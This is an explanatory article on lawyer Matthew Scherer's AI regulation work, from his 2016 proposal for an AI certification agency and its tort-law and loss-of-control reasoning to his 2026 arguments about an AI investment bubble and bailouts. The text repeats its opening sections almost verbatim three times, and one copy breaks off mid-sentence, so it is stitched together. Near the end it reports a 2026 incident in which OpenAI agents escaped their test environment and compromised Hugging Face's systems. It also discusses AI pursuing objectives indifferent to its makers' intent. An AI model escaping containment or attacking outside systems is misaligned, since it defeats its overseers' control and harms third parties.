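# Matthew Scherer's work on regulating AI, from a 2016 agency proposal to state law

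## Scherer's career and his view of AI risk in 2016 and 2026

Matthew U. Scherer is an American lawyer who writes about how government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Legal scholars know him mainly for *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article that proposed a federal agency to certify AI systems. His later work on hiring software and workplace monitoring is familiar to people who follow employment law and state legislation.

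### Career

Scherer has a law degree from Georgetown and a master's in education policy from the University of Pennsylvania. He spent several years as a judicial clerk and a county prosecutor, and he practiced employment law for both workers and employers, according to his Open Markets Institute staff profile. When the 2016 article appeared, he was an attorney at Buchanan Angeli Altschul & Sullivan in Portland, Oregon. He later worked at Littler Mendelson, a large firm that represents employers. He also wrote a blog, Law and AI, and the article cites a February 2016 post in which he tried to define an autonomous weapon.

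Public warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak first drew Scherer to the subject, according to *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (Conn, 2016), a report for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

He then moved to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington. On 6 November 2020, CDT advertised for someone to lead a new program on technology and the workplace (*Senior Policy Counsel, Worker Privacy*, 2020). The description fits the job Scherer later held, so he probably joined in the following months. His speaker profile at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists him under CDT for events in 2024, 2025 and 2026 (*Matthew Scherer*). At CDT he worked on AI in hiring and the monitoring of workers, and he served on Colorado's AI task force. By 28 May 2026 he had become a fellow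 at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. In November 2026 his author page at The Nation described him as a senior fellow at Open Markets and as the resident for AI at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank (*Matthew Scherer*, 2026).

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Most of Scherer's proposals rely on a few ideas from tort law, which determines when a person who causes harm must pay for it.

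A government can act on a dangerous product before or after it hurts someone. Drug approval works beforehand, which lawyers call *ex ante* regulation. A company may not sell a medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials. Tort law works afterwards, or *ex post*. It lets a company sell a product without prior approval, but if someone gets hurt, a court decides whether the company pays.

What an injured person has to prove depends on the liability standard. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, under negligence the pedestrian must show that the maker or operator failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that a sensible company would have run. Under strict liability, the pedestrian only has to show that the robot caused the injury, even if the maker and operator took reasonable care. Joint and several liability applies when there are several defendants. If a sensor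 supplier, a software company and an operator are all liable for $1 million, the pedestrian can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company then has to recover the others' shares. This protects the victim when one of the companies is bankrupt or hard to find.

Companies adjust to liability rules in advance. Scherer expected that joint and several liability would push firms to police their suppliers or bring development in house, and that strict liability would drive some out of the business. He also thought that liability after the fact might fail where a system poses a catastrophic risk. A damages award deters a company only if the company can pay it and someone is left to sue.

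### Risk in the 2016 article

In the article, Scherer borrowed the term "public risk" from the legal writer Peter Huber, who used it in 1985 for threats to health and safety that come from central or mass production, spread widely, and are largely beyond the understanding and control of the people exposed to them. Early writers on the subject had nuclear power, pollution and factory-made goods in mind. Scherer thought AI would produce many such risks and add a difficulty that older technologies did not pose, because a machine that acts on its own can escape its operator's control.

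He divided that loss of control into two kinds. A loss of local control occurs when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it. If a thief hijacks a delivery drone, the company has lost local control, though a person is still flying the drone. A loss of general control occurs when no human can control the system at all. Scherer wrote that either kind could result from a corrupted file, a security breach, a machine that reacts faster than people can, or flawed programming. He noted that even a general loss of control need not endanger the public much, so long as the system's objectives match the public's.

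It is hard to make a system's objective match what its makers intend. A system works toward the objective its programmers gave it, and if it can revise that objective, the original programming governs how. Scherer used an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a powerful system told to minimize human suffering may reason that people will always find some way to suffer, so the surest method is to end the human race. The system would not be acting out of malice. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Scherer wrote that the machine could know what its makers meant and be indifferent to it.

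He did not say that such a catastrophe was likely. He wrote that one could doubt the existential scenarios and still expect problems of control, and pointed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms moved markets faster than people could react. But he thought it would be necessary to act before any harm occurred if machines that could improve themselves far beyond human ability proved to be more than a theoretical possibility. His own proposal relied on liability and left uncertified systems on the market, but near the end of the paper he allowed that a regime like drug approval "might be necessary" if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

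In the acknowledgments, Scherer thanked Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger of AI escaping human control, and Daniel Dewey, who had researched the same danger at Oxford. He also cited MIRI's technical research agenda on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals.

### The argument of 2026

Ten years later Scherer treats those fears as a distraction. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) blog, he calls predictions of an AI jobs apocalypse "just as speculative as fears of AI-induced extinction". Much of the essay criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders, who told the Senate that superintelligent AI might threaten the human race. Sanders's report on job losses took its figure of 97 million jobs from ChatGPT's reading of federal job descriptions. Scherer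 also faults Sanders for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he calls a "doom-monger" with a "depressingly well-funded think tank". Yudkowsky co-founded that think tank, MIRI, whose former head Scherer had thanked in 2016.

His reasoning is that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, predict text but understand nothing about the world, so their errors are part of the design and more engineering will not remove them. So-called agents, he argues, are the same models linked together or connected to other software, and they tend to repeat and amplify the errors. He adds that national statistics show no gain in productivity, that most companies see no return on their AI spending, and that a 2025 study found programmers were 19% less productive with AI but believed it had made them faster by about the same amount.

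Most of Scherer's 2026 writing, though, is about finance. His Open Markets Institute report from that spring, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, compares the stock market with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

| Measure | Dot-com peak | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest US tech companies' share of the S&P 500 index | 15% | 36% |
| Value of US stock markets relative to yearly GDP | 150% | over 210% |
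| The same, with privately held companies included | 210% | 354% |

Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) planned to spend $770 billion on data centers and related equipment in 2026. Their AI revenue for 2025 was an estimated $25 billion. Borrowing covers a growing share of the difference. New debt for AI infrastructure reached $125 billion in the first ten months of 2025, over seven times the figure for the same months of 2024.

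The comparison of spending with revenue proves less on its own than it seems to, since nobody expects a data center to pay for itself in its first year. Scherer answers that AI chips go out of date in a few years, whereas fiber-optic cable from the dot-com years stayed useful for decades after its owners went bust, and that many of the loans fall due around 2029 or 2030. This seems to me the best part of his case, but I'm not certain, because the lifespan of the chips is disputed.

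## Scherer's career and his view of AI risk in 2016 and 2026

Matthew U. Scherer is an American lawyer who writes about how government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Legal scholars know him mainly for *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article that proposed a federal agency to certify AI systems. People who follow employment law and state legislation know his later work on hiring software and workplace monitoring.

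### Career

Scherer has a law degree from Georgetown and a master's in education policy from the University of Pennsylvania. He spent several years in the public sector as a judicial clerk and a county prosecutor, and he practiced employment law for both workers and employers, according to the Open Markets Institute's staff profile, *Matt Scherer*. When the 2016 article appeared, he was an attorney at Buchanan Angeli Altschul & Sullivan and lived in Portland, Oregon. He later worked at Littler Mendelson, a large firm that represents employers. He also wrote for the blog Law and AI, and the article cites a February 2016 post in which he tried to define an autonomous weapon.

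Public warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak first drew Scherer to the subject, according to *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (Conn, 2016). Conn wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

He then moved to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington. On 6 November 2020 CDT advertised for someone to lead new work on technology and the workplace (*Senior Policy Counsel, Worker Privacy*, 2020). The description fits the job Scherer came to hold, so he probably joined after that. IAPP's *Matthew Scherer*, a speaker profile from an association of privacy professionals, lists him under CDT for events in 2024, 2025 and 2026. At CDT he worked on AI in hiring and the monitoring of workers, and he served on Colorado's AI task force. By May 2026 he had become a fellow at the Open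 Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. In November his author page at The Nation, *Matthew Scherer* (2026), described him as a senior fellow at Open Markets and a resident for AI at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Most of Scherer's proposals turn on a few ideas from tort law, which decides when a person who causes harm must pay for it.

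A government can act on a dangerous product before or after it hurts someone. Drug approval is what lawyers call *ex ante* regulation, because a company may not sell a medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials. Tort law works *ex post*. If a product injures somebody, a court decides whether the company that sold it must pay.

The liability standard determines what an injured person must prove. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, a negligence standard requires the pedestrian to show that the maker or operator failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that a sensible company would have run. Under strict liability, the pedestrian only has to show that the robot caused the injury, however careful the company was. Joint and several liability applies when there are several defendants. If a sensor supplier, a software company and an operator are all liable for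 the same $1 million, the pedestrian can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares from them. This protects the victim when one of the companies is bankrupt or hard to find.

Companies adjust to these rules in advance. Scherer expected that joint and several liability might push firms to police their suppliers or bring development in house, and that strict liability might drive some out of the business. He also thought liability after the fact might fail where a system poses a catastrophic risk. A damages award deters only if the defendant can pay it and someone survives to sue.

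### Risk in the 2016 article

The article borrows the term "public risk" from the legal writer Peter Huber, who used it in 1985 for threats to health and safety that come from central or mass production, spread widely, and are largely beyond the understanding and control of the people exposed to them. Early writers on public risk had nuclear power, environmental threats and factory-made goods in mind. Scherer thought AI would produce many such risks and add a difficulty the older technologies lacked, because operators can lose control of a machine that acts on its own.

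Scherer distinguished two kinds of loss of control. A loss of local control occurs when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it. If a thief hijacks a delivery drone, the company has lost local control, though a person is still flying the drone. A loss of general control occurs when no human can control the system. Scherer wrote that either kind could result from a malfunction, a security breach, a machine reacting faster than people can, or flawed programming. He noted that even a general loss of control need not endanger the public much as long as the system's objectives match the public's.

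It is hard to make an AI system's objective match what its makers intend. A system works toward the objective its programmers gave it, and if it can revise that objective, the original programming governs how. Scherer used an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a powerful system told to minimize human suffering may conclude that people will always find some way to suffer, so the surest method is to end the human race. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Scherer added that the machine could understand what its makers meant and be indifferent to it.

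Scherer did not say that such a catastrophe was likely, and he wrote that one could doubt the existential scenarios and still expect problems of control. His example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms moved markets very quickly. But he thought preventive action would be necessary if machines that could improve themselves far beyond human ability proved to be more than theoretical. His own proposal relied on liability and left uncertified systems on the market, but near the end he allowed that a regime like drug approval "might be necessary" if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk.

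Scherer sought advice from Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of AI that escapes human control, and Daniel Dewey, who had researched the same danger at Oxford, and he thanked both in the acknowledgments. He also cited MIRI's technical research agenda on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals.

### The argument of 2026

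Ten years later Scherer treats those fears as a distraction. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) blog, he calls predictions of an AI jobs apocalypse "just as speculative as fears of AI-induced extinction". Much of the essay criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders, who told the Senate that superintelligent AI might threaten the human race, and whose report on job losses took its figure of 97 million jobs from ChatGPT's reading of federal job descriptions. Sanders also met Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, the think tank whose former head Scherer had thanked in 2016. Scherer now calls Yudkowsky a "doom-monger" with a "depressingly well-funded think tank".

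He holds this view because he thinks large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, predict text without understanding anything about the world. Their errors are therefore part of the design, he argues, and more engineering will not remove them. So-called agents are the same models linked together or connected to other software, and they often repeat and amplify the errors. He adds that national statistics show no gain in productivity, that most companies see no return on their AI spending, and that a 2025 study found programmers were 19% less productive with AI, though they believed it made them faster by about as much.

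Most of Scherer's 2026 writing, though, is about finance. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, an Open Markets Institute report he wrote alone that year, he compares the stock market with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

| Measure | Dot-com peak | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest US tech companies' share of the S&P 500 index | 15% | 36% |
| Value of US stock markets relative to yearly GDP | 150% | over 210% |
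| The same, with privately held companies included | 210% | 354% |

Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) planned to spend $770 billion on data centers and related equipment in 2026. Their AI revenue for 2025 was an estimated $25 billion. Borrowing covers a growing share of the difference. New debt for AI infrastructure reached $125 billion in the first ten months of 2025, over seven times the amount in the same period of 2024.

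On its own, the comparison of spending with revenue proves less than it seems to, because nobody expects a data center to pay for itself in its first year. Scherer responds that these assets do not last. Fiber-optic cable from the dot-com years stayed useful long after its owners went bankrupt, but AI chips go out of date quickly, and many of the loans fall due around 2029 or 2030. He also accuses the companies of hiding the problem by replacing chips every two to three years but spreading the cost over five or six in their accounts. For $60 billion of chips, spreading the cost over six years instead of three would cut the yearly expense from $20 billion to $10 billion. Yet in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), an interview of 28 May, he gave the productive life of a chip as two to three years, "maybe up to five or six". If the longer figure is right, the companies'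 accounts are fair and do not hide the problem.

### Overt and covert bailouts

Scherer expects the AI industry to ask for public money when the bubble bursts, and his Open Markets Institute report mostly answers the arguments he expects it to make. One is that America must beat China, and he replies that chatbots make too many errors to be a strategic asset. Another is that a crash would spread, and he replies that tech companies are not banks. When a large bank fails, bankruptcy can freeze money that its customers and other banks need at once. A chip maker holds no deposits, so an ordinary bankruptcy court can reorganize it or sell its parts. He would therefore let failing companies fail, stop the largest tech companies from buying firms such as OpenAI or Anthropic at fire-sale prices, and spend public money on workers, retirees and utility customers. Afterwards, he wants Congress to end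 the practices that fed the boom, such as suppliers funding their own customers and companies using shell companies to keep debt off their books.

His reply about contagion is less secure than he suggests. In *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, a Boston Globe article he co-wrote, he warns of harm worse than the 2008 financial crisis. Both statements can be true if the danger lies with the pension funds, insurers and private lenders that financed the data centers. But then somebody needs a quick way to wind up a failing lender, and Scherer concedes that existing law is too weak for that. *Brace for Impact*, a later report by the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform, covers those weak points in the financial system.

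In 1991, the law professor Cheryl Block distinguished overt bailouts, such as loans and guarantees for a failing firm, from covert ones, such as tax relief, looser rules or permission for a merger that antitrust law would normally forbid. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) applied her distinction to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation on 25 November, the week after the Senate passed the bill. They call the bill a covert bailout because it pledges no money to AI companies but would write many of the energy policies the companies favor into law and help them build data centers.

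The label fits poorly, because Block's category covers help for a business in distress, and faster permits for companies that are still expanding look more like ordinary favoritism. Investors had begun to sell, though. Nvidia's shares fell that month, and watchdogs urged lawmakers to rule out a rescue, as Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026) reported. Two of the article's other examples fit better. Over the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission signaled an exemption from key rules for some data-center debt, which makes risky loans easier to pass on to other investors. On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, which would leave more of the cost with the victims. Scherer had already objected in 2016 to AI companies that do not pay for the harm they cause.

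### Overvalued, powerful or dangerous

Scherer distinguishes between whether AI is powerful and whether investors have overpaid for it. In The Capitol Forum interview, he gives the example of the railroads, which transformed the American economy but also produced the bubble of the 1870s, because companies laid more track than anyone could use at the time. His financial argument therefore holds even if he is wrong about the technology.

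On the technology he has fared badly. By December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers checked step by step, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 19% result came from the tools of 2025 and is a poor guide to these. His mistake, I

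## Scherer's career and his view of AI risk in 2016 and 2026

Matthew U. Scherer is an American lawyer who writes about how government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Legal scholars know him mainly for *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2016 article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that proposed a federal agency to certify AI systems. People who follow employment law and state legislation know his later work on hiring software and workplace monitoring.

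### Career

Scherer has a law degree from Georgetown and a master's in education policy from the University of Pennsylvania. He spent several years in the public sector as a judicial clerk and a county prosecutor, and he practiced employment law for both workers and employers, according to his Open Markets Institute staff profile, *Matt Scherer*. When the 2016 article appeared, he was an attorney at Buchanan Angeli Altschul & Sullivan in Portland, Oregon. He later worked at Littler Mendelson, a large firm that represents employers. He also wrote for the blog Law and AI, and the article cites a February 2016 post in which he tried to define an autonomous weapon.

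Public warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak first drew Scherer to the subject, according to *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (Conn, 2016). Conn wrote the article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

He then moved to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington. On 6 November 2020, CDT's *Senior Policy Counsel, Worker Privacy* (2020) advertised a job leading new work on technology and the workplace. The description fits the job Scherer came to hold, so he probably joined after that. *Matthew Scherer*, a speaker profile from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists him under CDT for events in 2024, 2025 and 2026. His work there covered AI in hiring and the monitoring of workers, and he served on Colorado's AI task force. By May 2026 he had become a fellow at the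 Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. In November, The Nation's author page *Matthew Scherer* (2026) described him as a senior fellow there and as a resident for AI at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Most of Scherer's early proposals rely on a few ideas from tort law, which determines when a person who causes harm must pay for it.

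A government can act on a dangerous product before or after it hurts someone. Lawyers call acting beforehand *ex ante* regulation. Drug approval is an example, because a company may not sell a medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials. Tort law works afterwards, or *ex post*. If a product injures somebody, a court decides whether the company that sold it pays.

The liability standard determines what an injured person has to prove. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, a negligence standard requires the pedestrian to show that the maker or operator failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test that a sensible company would have run. Under strict liability, the pedestrian only has to show that the robot caused the injury. Joint and several liability applies when more than one defendant is liable. If a sensor supplier, a software company and an operator are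 all liable for $1 million, the pedestrian can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company then has to recover the others' shares. This protects the victim when one of the companies is bankrupt or hard to find.

Companies adjust to liability rules in advance. Scherer expected that joint and several liability might push firms to police their suppliers or bring development in house, and that strict liability might drive some out of the business. He also thought that liability after the fact might fail where a system poses a catastrophic risk. Damages deter a company only if it can pay them and someone is left to sue.

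### Risk in the 2016 article

In the article, Scherer borrows the term "public risk" from the legal writer Peter Huber, who used it in 1985 for threats to health and safety that come from central or mass production, spread widely, and are largely outside the understanding and control of the people exposed to them. Early writers on the subject had nuclear power, environmental threats and factory-made goods in mind. Scherer thought AI would produce many such risks and add a difficulty the older technologies lacked, because an operator can lose control of a machine that acts on its own.

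Scherer divided that loss of control into two kinds. A loss of local control occurs when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it. If a thief hijacks a delivery drone, the company has lost local control, though a person is still flying the drone. A loss of general control occurs when no human can control the system. Scherer wrote that either kind could result from a malfunction, a security breach, a machine that reacts faster than people can, or flawed programming. He noted that even a loss of general control need not endanger the public much, as long as the system's objectives match the public's.

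It is hard to make an AI system's objective match what its makers intend. The system works toward the objective its programmers gave it, and if it can revise that objective, the original programming determines how. Scherer took an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a powerful system told to minimize human suffering may conclude that people will always find some way to suffer, so the surest method is to end the human race. The system would do this without malice. Scherer, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that it could fully understand what its makers meant and be indifferent to it.

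Scherer wrote that one could doubt the existential scenarios and still expect problems of control. His example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms did great damage to markets in a very short time. He did not say that an existential catastrophe was likely, but he thought that if machines able to improve themselves far beyond human ability proved more than theoretical, it would be necessary to act before the harm occurred. His proposal relied on liability and left uncertified systems on the market, but near the end of the paper he allowed that a regime like drug approval "might be necessary" if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk.

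In the acknowledgments, Scherer thanked Luke Muehlhauser and Daniel Dewey for their advice. Muehlhauser had headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of AI that escapes human control, and Dewey had researched the same danger at Oxford. Scherer also cited MIRI's technical research agenda on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals.

### The argument of 2026

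Ten years later Scherer treats those fears as a distraction. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) blog, he calls predictions of an AI jobs apocalypse "just as speculative as fears of AI-induced extinction". He spends much of the essay criticizing Senator Bernie Sanders, who told the Senate that superintelligent AI might threaten the human race. Sanders's report on job losses took its figure of 97 million jobs from ChatGPT's reading of federal job descriptions. Sanders also met Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, whom Scherer calls a "doom-monger" with a "depressingly well-funded think tank". Scherer had thanked MIRI's former head in 2016.

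One reason he gives is that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, predict text without understanding anything about the world. He argues that their errors are therefore part of the design and that more engineering will not remove them. So-called agents are the same models linked together or connected to other software, and they often repeat and amplify the errors. He adds that national statistics show no gain in productivity, that most companies see no return on their AI spending, and that a 2025 study found programmers were 19% less productive with AI, though they believed it made them faster by about as much.

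Most of his 2026 writing, though, is about finance. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report that he wrote alone, Scherer compares the stock market with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

| Measure | Dot-com peak | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest US tech companies' share of the S&P 500 index | 15% | 36% |
| Value of US stock markets relative to yearly GDP | 150% | over 210% |
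| The same, with privately held companies included | 210% | 354% |

Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) planned to spend $770 billion on data centers and related equipment in 2026. Their AI revenue for 2025 was an estimated $25 billion. Borrowing covers a growing share of the difference. New debt for AI infrastructure reached $125 billion in the first ten months of 2025, over seven times the figure for the same months of 2024.

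Comparing spending with revenue is not enough on its own, since nobody expects a data center to pay for itself in its first year. Scherer responds that these assets do not last. Fiber-optic cable from the dot-com years stayed useful long after its owners went bankrupt, whereas AI chips go out of date quickly, and many of the loans fall due around 2029 or 2030. He also accuses the companies of hiding the problem by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years in their accounts, even though they replace them every two to three. For $60 billion of chips, using six years instead of three would cut the reported yearly cost from $20 billion to $10 billion. Yet in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), an interview of 28 May, he said the productive life of a chip was two to three years, "maybe up to five or six". If the longer figure is right, the companies' accounting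 is fair.

### Overt and covert bailouts

Scherer expects the industry to ask for public money when the bubble bursts, and he devotes much of the Open Markets Institute report to rebutting the arguments he expects for a bailout. He answers the claim that America must beat China by arguing that chatbots make too many errors to be a strategic asset. He also rejects the claim that a crash would spread, because tech companies differ from banks. When a large bank fails, bankruptcy can freeze money that its customers and other banks need at once. A chip maker holds no deposits, so an ordinary bankruptcy court can reorganize it or sell its parts. He would therefore let failing companies fail, stop the tech giants from buying up firms such as OpenAI or Anthropic in a fire sale, and spend public money on workers, retirees and utility customers. Afterwards, he wants policymakers to end the practices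 that fed the boom, such as deals in which a supplier funds its own customers and the use of shell companies to keep debt off the books.

Scherer's reply about contagion is less secure than he makes it sound. In *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, a Boston Globe article, he and a co-author warn of harm that could exceed the 2008 financial crisis. The reply and the warning can both be true if the danger lies with the pension funds, insurers and private lenders that financed the data centers. But someone would then need a quick way to wind up a failing lender, and Scherer concedes that existing law is too weak for that. *Brace for Impact*, a later report by the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform, examines those weak points in the financial system.

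In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation on 25 November, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) see the hallmarks of a covert bailout in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate had passed the week before. They borrow the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who in 1991 distinguished overt bailouts, such as loans and guarantees for a failing firm, from covert ones, such as tax relief, looser rules or permission for a merger that antitrust law would normally forbid. They apply it here because the bill, though it commits no money to AI companies, would write many of the energy policies those companies favor into law and help them build data centers.

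The label fits only loosely, because Block's category covers help for a business in distress, and easier permits for companies that are still expanding look more like ordinary favoritism. Investors had, however, begun to sell. Nvidia's shares fell that month, and watchdogs urged lawmakers to rule out a rescue, as Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026) reported; the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* makes the same demand. Two of the Nation article's other examples fit better. Over the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission signaled an exemption from key rules for some data-center debt, which makes risky loans easier to pass on to other investors. On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, which would leave more of the cost with the victims. On this point Scherer is close to his 2016 position that the price of an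 AI system should reflect the harm it might do.

### Overvalued, powerful or dangerous

Scherer separates the question of whether investors have overpaid for AI from the question of whether AI is powerful. In his interview with The Capitol Forum, he gives the example of the railroads, which transformed American transport but also produced the bubble of the 1870s because companies laid more track than anyone could use at the time. The financial argument therefore holds even if he is wrong about the technology.

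Scherer's view of the technology has held up badly. By December 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers checked step by step, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 19% result came from the tools of 2025 and is a poor guide to these newer systems. Scherer argues from AI's errors without accounting for checking. A model that is often wrong can still produce reliable work if something tests each answer and throws out the failures. His complaint holds up better where no such test exists. He cites Khan Academy's AI tutor, which by his account closed in April 2026 because students and teachers did not find it useful enough. A lender also cannot judge from a mathematical proof whether a data center will earn back its cost.

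The 2026 essay is thin on whether AI is dangerous. Scherer rejects the extinction scenario because he thinks the machines are not capable enough, and in the bailout report he doubts that superintelligence is "even a coherent concept", though in 2016 he had quoted Bostrom's definition of it without objection. He does not return to his 2016 worry about a system that acts without regard to its makers' intent, which never required a machine to be wise or to care about anything. Yet in the essay he follows the scientists Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West in describing language models as machines that produce statements without regard to whether they are true. Once such a model can operate other software, it is not far from the system that worried him in 2016.

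The worry about control is also no longer hypothetical. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within weeks of one another in 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the 2016 article's terms, that was a loss of local control. It is not evidence that people are about to lose control of AI altogether, but it bears on Scherer's earlier position that regulation is needed before harm occurs once such systems are more than a theory. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) already treats the prospect of such systems as a serious matter for lawyers.

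Scherer also defends his stance on strategic grounds, arguing that policymakers who accept that AI will soon transform everything end up debating on the industry's terms. He admits that deference would make sense if that premise had merit, so this reason depends on the claim about capability.

The essay does not mention the 2016 article or explain why his view changed. His career may be part of the reason. Colorado Lawyer (2024) described a rift between an "AI Ethics" camp, concerned with discrimination and other present injustices, and an "AI Alignment" camp, concerned with long-term threats to civilization, and gave Colorado's law as an example of the Ethics approach. Scherer had advice from the Alignment camp when he wrote the 2016 article, and then spent his years at CDT on the Ethics camp's concerns.

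## The 2016 proposal for an AI certification agency

Scherer posted a draft of his article online in May 2015, about a year before the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology published it. At the time, almost no law dealt with AI, apart from a few state rules on drones and self-driving cars. He proposed that Congress pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA), which would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. A company could still sell an uncertified system, but it would face much harsher liability if the system hurt someone. Nobody introduced AIDA in Congress, and it is unrelated to the Canadian bill with the same initials.

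### Why Scherer thought AI was hard to regulate

A regulator needs a definition of AI, but Scherer could not find a satisfactory one. Definitions tied to human abilities keep shifting. People once treated chess as a mark of intelligence, but after a computer beat the world's best player in 1997, many decided that chess had never required it. Definitions based on goals replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is also hard to define. If a goal is any end that someone can state precisely, even a stamping machine has one. A test of rational action would cover harmless video-game opponents and miss a dangerous program that behaves erratically. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them, and he admitted that this definition was circular.

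John Danaher, who discussed the article in two posts for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, doubted that this was a serious obstacle. Governments already regulate energy, medicine and transport, which are also vague terms. He would put a broad definition in the statute and let regulators decide which systems deserve attention.

The next difficulty Scherer identified was that AI systems do things their designers do not expect. Chess programs play moves that break the basic rules of human strategy. C-Path, a machine-learning program that studied breast cancer tissue, found that the supportive tissue around a tumor predicted a patient's outcome better than the cancer cells did, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Scherer thought these programs reach such results because they search far more possibilities than a person can and lack the habits of thought that lead people to rule out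 a good answer, not because they are creative. Companies want this ability, so he expected them to keep building systems that surprise their designers.

Surprising behavior by an AI matters in court because of superseding cause, a doctrine under which a careless company can escape liability if a later event contributed to the harm in a way that relieves the company of responsibility. If a household robot learned a dangerous habit in its owner's home, its maker could argue that the robot's experiences after the sale were a superseding cause because no designer could have predicted them. The victim might then collect nothing. The chess and C-Path examples are only partial evidence of this problem, since neither program injured anyone, and Scherer conceded that a chess program that makes a strange move is still only playing chess. Danaher also pointed out that the law already has forms of liability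 that do not depend on foreseeing the harm, including strict liability and an employer's liability for its employees.

Scherer also thought that the way people develop AI would make it hard to regulate in advance. He described the research as discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque. Discreet research needs little visible infrastructure. Nobody can hide a nuclear plant, but a programmer can work on AI in a dorm room. In diffuse research, the people working on a single component may be far apart. On 2 April 2015, for example, nine people made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Research is discrete when different groups build the parts of a system at different times without coordinating, so the designer of a part may never learn where it ends up. It is opaque when makers can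 keep a system's inner workings secret and outsiders cannot easily reconstruct them. Mechanics know how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together, but Scherer doubted that the same would be true of AI.

These traits make it hard for a regulator to find the developers and for a victim to work out whom to sue. Yet Scherer thought finding the developers was less of a problem than it seemed, because large companies were already buying up AI companies. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in January 2014. He also thought advanced AI might need enormous computing power, in which case only governments and large corporations could build it for many years. The scale of spending on data centers in 2026 suggests he was right about the most capable systems.

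### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer proposed dividing the work among three institutions according to what each does well. Elected legislators have the best claim to decide questions of value, such as how much public risk is acceptable and whether a machine should ever replace human judgment in policing or war. They have little technical knowledge and little time to acquire it. After the 2012 elections, the Democrats' House campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. But legislators can delegate the technical work and take the power back if they dislike the results. Scherer had Congress in mind because he thought a single state could regulate only a small part of AI research, though he later spent much of his career on state bills.

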